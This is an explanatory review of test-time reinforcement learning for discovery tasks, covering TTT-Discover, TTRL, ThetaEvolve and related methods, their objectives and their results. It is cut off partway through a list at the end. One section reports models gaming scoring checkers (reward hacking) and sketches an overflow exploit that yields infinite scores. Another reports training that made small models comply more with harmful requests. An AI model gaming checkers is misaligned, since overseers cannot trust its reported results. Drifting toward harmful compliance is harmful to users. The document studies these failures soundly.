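Suppose one model writes programs that all score 0.7, while another writes programs that score 1.0 in 1% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The second model averages just 0.01, but if the record is 0.9, it is the only one that can break it. In 512 attempts, it has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.99⁵¹²) of doing so at least once.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average, so it would favour the first model, although TTT-Discover needs only one good solution.

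An average also gives little credit for a small improvement on the record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a kernel (a program that runs on a graphics processor) with a record time of 2,000 microseconds. Reducing this to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but if the reward is inverse running time, the reward for the faster kernel is only about 5% higher than for a copy of the record-holding one.

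### The entropic objective

TTT-Discover replaces the average with the entropic objective,

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over the attempts the model might make from a given starting point, and β is a positive number that controls how much the highest rewards count. Take four attempts with rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. Their average is 0.7 and their maximum is 1.0. J divided by β is 0.72 when β is 1, 0.87 when β is 10 and 0.99 when β is 100, so raising β moves the objective from the average towards the maximum.

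In the update, an attempt with reward R gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / (mean of e^(βR) over the group).

The weights average 1, so the system subtracts 1 from each weight to get the advantage, which determines whether an attempt becomes more or less probable. The table compares this with the ordinary advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average.

| Reward | Ordinary advantage | Entropic weight (β = 10) | Entropic advantage |
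|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.03 | −0.97 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.07 | −0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.81 |
| 1.0 | +0.3 | 3.72 | +2.72 |

The ordinary update gives no weight to the attempt that scored 0.7, because that score is exactly average. The entropic update discourages that attempt almost as much as the worst one and reinforces only the best. The actual implementation compares each attempt with the average of the others, which favours the best attempt even more. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

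No single value of β works throughout a run. Early on, a large β can make training unstable because a few lucky attempts dominate the update. Later, the rewards bunch together, and a small β hardly distinguishes them. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group of 64 attempts. It normalizes the weights to add up to 1 and raises β until their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, reaches ln 2. The divergence would be ln 2, for instance, if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally.

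In the example, this rule gives a β of about 6.6 and a weight of 3.2 for the best attempt. With rewards of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 1.00, a fixed β of 10 would produce weights between 0.80 and 1.33, and the model would learn little. The rule would raise β to about 66 and again give the best attempt a weight of 3.2.

As with GRPO, the model learns nothing when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so the method needs a graded score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call problems with rare or pass-or-fail rewards the most important direction for future work.

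### Choosing a starting point

The selection rule is a version of the one AlphaZero uses to pick moves. It gives each solution s in the buffer the score

Q(s) + c · (R_max − R_min) · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward among the programs the model has written directly from s, or the reward of s itself if the model has not yet built on it. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer, and R_max − R_min is the range of rewards in the buffer. T is the total number of times the system has started from any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has started from s or a descendant of s, and c is 1. The second term is therefore largest for high-ranking solutions that the system has rarely built on.

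In AlphaZero, Q is an average, since a move that usually loses is bad even if it once led to a win. TTT-Discover uses the maximum instead. Suppose 63 of the 64 programs written from solution A crash and the other scores 0.9, while all 64 written from solution B score 0.6. A's average is only 0.014, but A has produced the better program. The rule also keeps a solution's ancestors and descendants out of the same batch, so the eight starting points come from separate lines of work.

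This may still not be enough exploration. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CURIO* that an objective that strongly favours high rewards can lead the model to abandon a promising direction before it produces good results. They add a bonus for unusual choices of token. A small network predicts how each token will change the language model's internal state, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is worse.

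With Qwen3 models, adding the bonus to training improved the three-run average on five of six mathematical tasks. On the sixth, circle packing, it matched the best known result. The bonus also led to programs with more varied structures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that varied code may not contain different ideas, and that a poorly predicted token may not lead to a useful result.

### Results on mathematical problems

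The Erdős minimum overlap problem, from 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets A and B of equal size so that the most common difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, choosing A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} makes the difference −2 occur twice, as 1 − 3 and 2 − 4. With A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3}, each difference occurs only once.

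The open problem is to find the limit of the smallest achievable count divided by n as n grows. Mathematicians can bound this limit from above with a step function that gives the share of numbers in each region that belong to A. The public table *Erdős minimum overlap constant* lists upper bounds falling from 0.5 in 1955 to 0.380927 in 2016. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound to 0.380924 with a function of 95 steps, and TTT-Discover to 0.380876 with an asymmetric function of 600 steps.

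This improvement is 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, but TTT-Discover closed only about 2.5% of the remaining gap to the best lower bound, 0.379005. The frozen model also beat AlphaEvolve's bound, reaching 0.380906 with the same number of attempts.

TTT-Discover also improved the upper bound for the first autocorrelation inequality. For a non-negative function f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, let f∗f be its convolution with itself, which measures how much f overlaps with a reversed and shifted copy. The goal is to minimize the ratio of the peak of f∗f to the square of the area under f. A flat function of height 1 has an area of 1/2 and a peak of 1/2, so the ratio is 0.5/0.25 = 2. The best human construction reached 1.50973, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.50317. TTT-Discover reached 1.50287 using a step function with 30,000 steps.

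The model's early programs in this run used gradient-based optimisation and lowered the bound to about 1.510. It then switched mostly to linear programming, which lowered the bound to about 1.504. The last gains came from programs that worked only on the few positions where f∗f was close to its peak. These are new heuristics for one objective, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not intervene in the run. But later prompts also included successful programs from the buffer, so the sequence does not show how much of this knowledge was in the weights.

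### Results on kernels, contests and biology

Entrants in the TriMul competition wrote fast kernels for triangular matrix multiplication, an operation used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. On an Nvidia H100 processor, TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. TTT-Discover timed kernels only on the H100 during training, but this kernel was also the fastest on three other processors. On the A100, it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 15% on every processor, but their figures for the B200 show a reduction in running time of about 12%.

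The competition's organisers found the kernel's strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. The kernel combines more of the small operations, which reduces memory traffic, and leaves the large matrix multiplication to an existing library. It also stores intermediate results in a less precise number format. The rules allow this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical problems in full workloads.

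The other engineering tasks were two past AtCoder contests, in which programmers write heuristics for hard optimisation problems. The table shows scores for these contests and a biology task.

| Task (higher is better) | Best human or standard method | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder: enclosing fish with a net | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder: scheduling upgrades | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
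| Denoising, blood cells | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |
| Denoising, second data set | 0.64 | – | 0.73 |

Both AtCoder scores would have won narrowly. The score in the first contest was 0.01% ahead of the best human's, and the score in the second was 0.005% ahead of the earlier AI system's.

The biology task was to remove measurement noise from data showing which genes are active in individual cells. TTT-Discover began with the code of MAGIC, a widely used method, and trained on data from the pancreas. The final program scored well on two data sets not used in training. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, came close using the same model with its weights frozen, scoring 0.70 and 0.71. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, cautioned that a better score on the benchmark may not lead to new biological insights.

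### Where TTT-Discover fell short

The aim in the second autocorrelation inequality is to find a function f that brings a ratio measuring how flat f∗f is as close as possible to its upper limit. TTT-Discover reached 0.9591, below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610.

TTT-Discover also failed to beat the best human entry in a competition to speed up multi-head latent attention (MLA), a component of DeepSeek's language models. On three machines with the target AMD processor, its best kernels took 1,669, 1,706 and 1,671 microseconds, compared with 1,654, 1,689 and 1,669 for the top human kernel. The measurements were too noisy to establish a clear gap.

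The checker may be part of the cause. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could not get enough AMD processors for training, so they timed the kernels on Nvidia H200s and hoped the gains would carry over to AMD hardware, as they had for TriMul. The MLA kernels also relied mainly on a particular configuration of an automatic compiler, with little hand-written optimisation.

### Whether training on one problem helps with others

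ThetaEvolve, by Wang and colleagues, appeared about two months before TTT-Discover. It combines GRPO training with a program database like AlphaEvolve's, and its main model has only 8 billion weights. It also penalises programs that repeat something already in the database, because the model could otherwise earn a good reward by copying a strong program it had already found.

The 8-billion-parameter model set records on two problems, though neither record is strong evidence for learning. On the first autocorrelation inequality, it improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 1.50316 to 1.50313 by making small changes to AlphaEvolve's solution. Without that starting point, it reached only 1.5068.

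The other record was for packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The model beat AlphaEvolve's original result both with and without training. ThetaEvolve's evaluator allows overlaps of up to one millionth, so Wang and colleagues shrank their circles slightly to show that the improvement didn't depend on this tolerance. TTT-Discover later matched the best known packing, also with an 8-billion-weight model.

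Wang and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that training on one problem can help on others. To test this, they trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, on circle packing for 150 steps, froze it, and used it to search for solutions to other problems. Its average results were clearly better than the original model's and often as good as those of a model trained on the new problem, but its best results improved only slightly.

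The model's improvement probably doesn't come mainly from learning to write its edits in the required format. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a different autocorrelation problem with a reward for correct formatting alone, and it did no better than the untrained model. The model that improved may have learned general habits for improving an optimisation program, which would help on all of these problems because their setups are very similar. The experiment doesn't test transfer to a very different kind of task, or whether a larger model, which may already have these habits, would gain as much.

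Training inside the growing database also matters. When Wang and colleagues made every attempt start from the same initial program, the trained model did worse than a frozen model that could build on its earlier programs. An untrained model almost never writes an excellent program in one attempt, so reinforcement learning has little to reward until smaller improvements have accumulated.

### Training a small adviser

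TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve both depend on fast evaluation, since each training step uses 512 attempts. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight attempts for tasks where scoring one candidate can require training a machine-learning model for up to 20 minutes.

The tasks also involve complicated code, which a small model often gets wrong. If one model both chooses and implements an idea, a good idea with a bug earns the same low reward as a bad idea. PACEvolve++ therefore trains an adviser with 4 or 8 billion weights to propose and select ideas, while a frozen Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the code. Jiang and colleagues divide the work in the same way.

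Yan and colleagues argue that the entropic objective puts too much weight on outliers late in a search. Small groups plausibly make this worse. If one attempt scores higher than the rest and the others tie, TTT-Discover's rule for β gives the outlier about 31% of the total weight in a group of 64, but about 63% in a group of eight. If the outlier's score is a lucky measurement, most of the update in the group of eight reinforces noise.

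PACEvolve++ starts with the ordinary advantage, which lets the adviser learn from every attempt while the ideas still differ a lot. It then gradually shifts to a measure of how much each attempt adds to the best result in a small subset. For the rewards 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, there are six possible pairs. The attempt that scored 1.0 raises the maximum of its three pairs by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which adds up to 1.2, or 0.20 when divided by six. The same calculation gives 0.05, 0.017 and 0 for the others. The best attempt therefore gets four times as much credit as the second best, compared with 20 times for the entropic weights at β = 10. (The real system uses subsets of four, and rescales both measures before it combines them.)

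Yan and colleagues tested PACEvolve++ on balancing the load between processors, recommending videos and predicting the effects of protein mutations. On the last two tasks, it got better final results than the version without training. On load balancing, both reached a near-optimal solution, but PACEvolve++ needed half as many attempts. Its training objective also outperformed those of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve inside the same search system.

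These comparisons come from single runs, because repeating them was too expensive, and some differences are small. They also test TTT-Discover's objective with much smaller groups than its developers used. The result supports using a different objective when attempts are expensive, but provides little evidence about which is better when 512 attempts per step are affordable.

### Whether the records still stand

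TTT-Discover's record on the Erdős problem lasted about two months. Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026) lists a bound of 0.380871 from March 2026, also with 600 steps. In June, *EurekAgent* (2026) reported 0.380870 from a system built on the frozen model GLM-5.1. The paper also claimed new records for the first autocorrelation inequality and circle packing.

A system can therefore beat these records without updating any weights. However, GLM-5.1 is a different model from gpt-oss-120b, and TTT-Discover's solutions were already public, so EurekAgent's results do not show that training was unnecessary in January.

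The margins of improvement have become extremely small. EinsteinArena's *open-problem-bounds*, a collection of results by AI agents, lists 1.50286286 for the first autocorrelation inequality, where the previous best was 1.50286290. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) credits Together AI with the best upper bounds on both this problem and the Erdős problem.

The bound for the second autocorrelation inequality, where TTT-Discover had failed, has also improved. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents on EinsteinArena raised AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.9610 to 0.9626 by building on one another's solutions. EinsteinArena's own list shows a lower bound of 0.961206 for its agents and credits 0.96258 to another system, ImprovEvolve, whose solution had not been published.

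TTT-Discover's denoising program has probably lost its lead as well. *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model that can search the web for useful methods. It reports beating the best earlier denoising result, set by SimpleTES (also with a frozen model), at about a seventh of the estimated cost. It is less clear whether anyone has since beaten the TriMul and AtCoder results.

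## Learning when no reliable checker exists

TTT-Discover can learn from its own attempts because a program scores each one, but most questions have no such program. If a model answers a competition problem with 12, nothing in the question shows whether 12 is right. Reinforcement learning still needs a reward, so some systems calculate one from the model's own answers, while others train on similar questions with known answers. Even when a checker exists, it may accept answers that don't solve the problem.

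### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers a question N times, which gives final answers a₁, …, a_N. The most common answer becomes the label y*, and each attempt then earns

R(aᵢ) = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO updates the weights, the updated model answers again, and a new vote sets the next label. In the main experiments, the system took each vote over 64 answers and trained on 32 of them.

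Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Seven answers are 12, five are 15, and the other four are all different. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, and the average reward is 7/16, or about 0.44. Each attempt that ended in 12 counts as +0.56, and every other attempt counts as −0.44. If the right answer is 15, the update makes the wrong answer more likely and discourages the five correct attempts as strongly as the four stray ones. The next vote will probably produce 12 again, with a larger majority.

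He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how this process develops. Let p be the share of answers that match the majority, and let λ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update changes p to

p′ = p·e^(1/λ) / (p·e^(1/λ) + 1 − p).

With λ = 1, the share of 12s in the example rises from 44% to 68%, then 85%, then 94% over three rounds, while the share of 15s falls from 31% to 3%. A real update shifts the shares by less. But if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely, its share approaches 100%, whether or not it is right.

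Taking more samples does not solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong votes caused by unlucky sampling from those caused by a model that favours the wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote over 15 samples picks the right answer about 21% of the time, and a vote over 63 samples only about 5% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, these figures rise to about 79% and 95%. A larger vote reveals the model's preference more reliably, but nothing inside the model shows whether that preference is correct.

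### How much TTRL improved scores

TTRL usually trains on all of a benchmark's questions at once, without their answers, and is then evaluated on the same questions. The model goes through MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 10 times, and AIME 2024, a much smaller and harder set, 80 times. This is more like Evariste's training on unproved benchmark theorems than like work on a single problem.

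The table shows the average percentage of correct answers before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
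| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The mathematics scores rose a lot, while the science scores barely changed. TTRL also helped DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, raising its AIME 2024 score from 51.7% to 69.2%.

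On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average single-answer score after training was more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority-vote score. If training had only made the model consistently give its original majority answers, its score could not have exceeded that majority-vote score. On some problems, the majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training.

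Training a model on one problem can apparently improve its answer to another. He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, yet its answers to two problems it had not trained on changed from wrong to right. They rewarded the model's confidence in its own text rather than agreement between answers, but the two rewards have a similar effect because both make the model's likely outputs even more likely.

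Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call the "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers varied so much that the most common one made up just 16.6% of the total. Most of the others were also wrong, so their reward of 0 was correct.

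The 92% figure makes this explanation look stronger than it is. If 100 answers to a question include 17 that share the most common wrong answer, 3 that are right and 80 that are wrong in other ways, the rewards are correct for the 80. But those rewards are all zeros, which don't teach the model the right answer, and the update reinforces only the 17 wrong answers.

### What the gains consist of

Some of the improvement on MATH-500 may have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them, and its responses averaged 624 tokens. The model seems to have improved partly by learning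 to stop and state its answer. On the hardest level, where learning this would help less, the score rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

Experiments with deliberately useless rewards raise a more serious doubt. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can improve substantially even when the rewards are random or incorrect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards. The random reward is a coin flip. The inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third gives 1 to answers that match an incorrect majority vote, as TTRL does unintentionally when its majority is wrong.

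A coin-flip reward contains no information about the question, so any improvement from training on it must draw on something the model could already do. The model may have seen the benchmark during its original training, in which case almost any update might bring out a memorised answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also describes training that activates memorised shortcuts.

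*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. Training methods often clip updates, which limits how far one update can change a probability. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. The paper's training problems do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so contamination may not be the whole explanation.

These findings matter for TTRL because its most striking results come from Qwen2.5-Math. Zuo and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues as a reason to test other model families. The effect isn't confined to Qwen, since Llama 3.1-8B gained about 8 points on average across the four benchmarks, compared with about 24 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training each model for the same number of steps with random rewards and comparing the results would isolate the contribution of the vote.

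The closest evidence on training with a single question is less encouraging. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, again with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was correct. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. A model trained on only one question can't learn from others, so training mostly increases its confidence in the answer it already preferred.

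### When training collapses

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a large set of math problems, using majority votes as the reward, and compared this with training on the correct answers. The two methods did about equally well at first. The voting reward then kept rising while accuracy on separate tests fell, because a model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. Adjusting the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

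Some researchers recommend majority voting for small collections of test questions, where the changes to the model seem to stay more local. Results from Wang, Wang and colleagues only partly support this. They applied TTRL to all 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. Scores rose in 23 and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Two of the collapses happened on AIME 2025, which has just 30 problems. Those two models started with scores of 0.8% and 0.3%, so their votes were almost always wrong.

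The largest measured loss was on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. All these scores were measured after a fixed amount of training. Choosing the best point during training would have given higher scores, but that requires the correct answers, which are not available in real use.

Several newer methods try to make the vote safer. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and protects earlier unanimous answers from later votes that contradict them. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, but collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same two models as TTRL. It also does not protect against a majority that is confident but wrong.

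*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards the information in less common answers, which may include the right one. Both approaches rely on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with an outside tool, so a wrong answer can be rejected as the label even when it is the most common. This can correct an error the model makes consistently, provided the tool can test the answer.

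### Practising on similar questions

A test-time curriculum trains the model on other questions, so training does not require guessing the answer to the target question. *Learning on the Job* (2025) starts with a set of target tasks and a large existing collection of training tasks, each with a checker that marks an attempt right or wrong. The model selects the training tasks that suit its targets, then trains on them with reinforcement learning before it attempts the targets.

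For example, if the target is a hard question about remainders, the curriculum might contain 500 number theory problems with known answers. Suppose the model has learned a false rule about remainders. Majority voting could reward it every time it used the rule. In the curriculum, the rule leads to wrong answers on some of the problems, and those attempts earn no reward.

Earlier work had models choose their own practice material but trained them by imitation, which limited them to problems with worked solutions.

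The rewards in a curriculum are reliable, but the problems may not be relevant. A collection of competition questions might contain nothing that helps with an open research problem. AlphaProof avoids this by generating variants of its target problem and checking them with Lean. A curriculum, however, is limited to problems that already have a checker.

### Checkers that accept bad answers

Programs that score solutions to open problems are usually more reliable than a vote, but they can have bugs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested search and weight updates on three mathematical problems and, on one of them, found programs that got high scores by exploiting the checker (reward hacking).

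The problem was to find a set U of whole numbers, including 0, that has many different differences and few different sums. Write |U−U| for the number of distinct differences, |U+U| for the number of distinct sums, and m for the largest number in U. The score is

1 + log(|U−U| / |U+U|) / log(2m + 1).

If U is {0, 1, 3}, the sums are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the differences are the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3. The score is therefore 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.08.

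Beck and colleagues responded by adding checks on the type and size of the values. Their final checker accepts only a one-dimensional list of distinct, non-negative whole numbers that includes 0. It also requires the reported score to be finite, rejects numbers too large for the computer's arithmetic, and recalculates the score from the set.

They don't describe the exploits, but a made-up example shows why such checks matter. Some number formats store only whole numbers from 0 to 255 and return to 0 after that. If m is 128, then 2m + 1 should be 257, but in this format it becomes 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the formula divides by zero and can return an infinite score. Recalculating the score in the same format would not catch this, because the two infinite values would match.

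Rounding tolerances can also matter when records differ by tiny margins. In the same paper's version of the Erdős minimum overlap problem, a program submits a function and a claimed bound. The checker accepts the claim if it is within about 0.0001 of the recalculated bound, a tolerance roughly four times the margin by which Beck and colleagues beat AlphaEvolve on this problem. Relying on the claimed bound could therefore lead to reporting a record that the function does not achieve, so comparisons of records have to use the recalculated bound.

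The circle-packing checker allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻¹⁰ during the search, but Beck and colleagues set this tolerance to zero when they verified their best packing. Two competing results posted online failed this stricter check. After Beck and colleagues shrank the circles in those packings to remove the overlap, one was slightly worse than their own and the other was better by about 10⁻¹⁵. They caution that at this level of precision, the order of the computer's calculations can determine whether a packing is valid.

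These problems can also affect frozen models. Hill Sampling keeps the best program found so far and prompts a frozen model to improve it, so a program with a falsely high score becomes the starting point for every later attempt. The model has access to the checker's code, which helps it write valid answers but may also help it find loopholes. Deleting the bad program from the record is enough to repair such a search. But if the system has also updated the model's weights, the model may keep producing the same trick even when the search restarts without that program.

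Training with TTT-Discover's entropic objective can also magnify ordinary measurement errors, and Yan and colleagues point to the same problem in a common version of GRPO. This version divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0.9000, 0.9001, 0.9002 and 0.9003 produce the same update sizes as rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If the small differences are noise, the model still gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

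### Effects on behaviour outside the task

Training on a test problem can also change how a model responds to unrelated requests. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model with TTRL on AMC problems for 250 steps. Before and after training, they gave it three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful help and used another model to judge how often it complied.

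Training on mathematics alone had little effect. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the share of harmful responses changed by no more than six percentage points. The exception was Llama 3.2-3B, whose share fell from 35% to 5% on one set.

The results changed when the researchers added 50 ordinary, harmless instructions to the mathematics problems. The table shows, in percentages, harmful responses on one of the prompt sets before and after this mixed training, and the effect on AMC scores.

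| Model | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | AMC score, mathematics only | AMC score, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 | 38 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 | 25 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 9 | 22 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4 | 20 | 31.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3-8B | 1 | 3 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

Every model became more willing to give harmful help and gained less in mathematics. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded following instructions in general, which made the models more willing to follow harmful ones. The comparison with mathematics-only training is not perfectly matched, because mixed training ran for 350 steps instead of 250 to give the models the same amount of mathematics practice.

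The way the system counted votes may have contributed. TTRL works best when responses end in a short answer such as a number, but a request for a letter or an explanation has no single final answer. The system used the last token of each response as its vote, so it could reward two quite different responses for ending with the same token. Refusals often end in similar wording, so their votes match easily.

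This may explain what happened when the researchers mixed harmful requests into the training instead. Models that mostly refused usually came to refuse more. On one set of requests, for example, Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate of harmful responses fell from 27% to 5%. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already complied with 82% of the requests in another set, complied with 94% after training on similar ones.

The models were small and the vote was poorly suited to the added instructions, so the effect may not be the same size in systems like TTT-Discover that train on one scored problem. Khattar and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on, which a per-problem system can discard when it finishes. Until then, any change in the model's refusals affects the rest of its work on the problem.

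## Weight updates against search and memory at the same budget

Researchers who compare weight updates with a frozen model usually hold the number of attempts equal, because attempts are easy to count. This favours training, which uses additional compute to calculate an update from each attempt.

### Repeated sampling and evolutionary search

TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts at each problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave a frozen copy of the same model, gpt-oss-120b, the same number of independent attempts on every problem except circle packing. On some problems they also ran OpenEvolve, which prompts the frozen model with its earlier programs.

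| Task | Best of 25,600, frozen | OpenEvolve, frozen | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower) | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| MLA kernel, first machine, microseconds (lower) | 2,286 | – | 1,669 |
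| AtCoder, fishing net (higher) | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| AtCoder, scheduling (higher) | 772,429,752 | – | 848,414,228 |
| Denoising, blood cells (higher) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover had the best result in every row, but its lead varied widely. Its TriMul kernel was 4.6 times as fast as the best one from repeated sampling. On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover improved the best human bound by 0.000051. Repeated sampling, which makes independent attempts with a frozen model, improved it by 0.000021, about 40% as much.

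The type of task may explain part of this. In the mathematical tasks, the program's own numerical search finds much of the solution, whereas in the kernel tasks the model has to get every detail right itself. However, repeated sampling failed to match even the best human bound on the first autocorrelation inequality, which has the same format as the Erdős problem.

Best-of-N is also a weak baseline, because no attempt can build on another. OpenEvolve is a fairer comparison, and it almost matched TTT-Discover on denoising. But its prompts grew very long during the search, and the model's context window holds only 32,768 tokens for the prompt and response together. Many responses were therefore cut off. Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to OpenEvolve's design, so it had fewer usable attempts than the nominal 25,600.

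### Training without reuse, and reuse without training

Unlike best-of-N, TTT-Discover reuses earlier solutions as starting points and trains the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes on the TriMul task, giving every version the same number of attempts.

| Training | Starting point for each attempt | Best kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original code | 5,352 |
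| For the average reward | The original code | 5,329 |
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | The original code | 5,274 |
| None | Earlier solutions, by TTT-Discover's rule | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | Earlier solutions, by TTT-Discover's rule | 1,986 |
| Entropic objective, fixed β | Earlier solutions, by TTT-Discover's rule | 1,484 |
| Entropic objective, adaptive β | Earlier solutions, by a simpler rule | 1,329 |
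| Entropic objective, adaptive β | Earlier solutions, by TTT-Discover's rule | 1,203 |

Reuse alone sped up the best kernel by a factor of 2.6, and adding training sped it up by a further factor of 1.7. Training without reuse improved it by less than 2%. The model apparently needs good programs to build on before the weight updates can reinforce anything useful. This fits ThetaEvolve's finding that training fails when every attempt starts from the same program.

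The training objective matters as much as reuse. With reuse, ordinary training for the average reward improved on the frozen model by only about 4%, so someone who tested only that version would probably have concluded that weight updates were a waste of compute.

By contrast, the rule for choosing a starting point could be quite crude. The simpler rule in the table, ε-greedy, usually takes the best solution so far and picks at random 10% of the time. Its best kernel ran in 1,329 microseconds, faster than the best human kernel at 1,371. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say a lucky early kernel helped this run, and that more tuning might have improved any of the weaker versions. Each figure is the runtime of the best kernel from a single run, so the large gaps are more trustworthy than the small ones.

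On this task, then, weight updates clearly gave a benefit that reusing earlier programs did not. But the frozen version kept only a buffer of programs, with no written lessons from them.

### Written lessons in place of weight updates

Test-Time Memory Evolution, Liu and colleagues' system, adds such notes to TTT-Discover's search and turns off the training. It keeps the notes in two memories. The guideline memory holds up to 24 practical rules, such as a note that a function for drawing random numbers does not accept a particular argument, with the correct way to write the call. The strategy memory holds ideas that improved a program's score. For the first autocorrelation inequality, one such idea is that when f∗f reaches its peak at several positions, the program should average the gradients from all of them instead of using just one.

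A round has four steps.

1. TTT-Discover's selection rule picks eight earlier programs.
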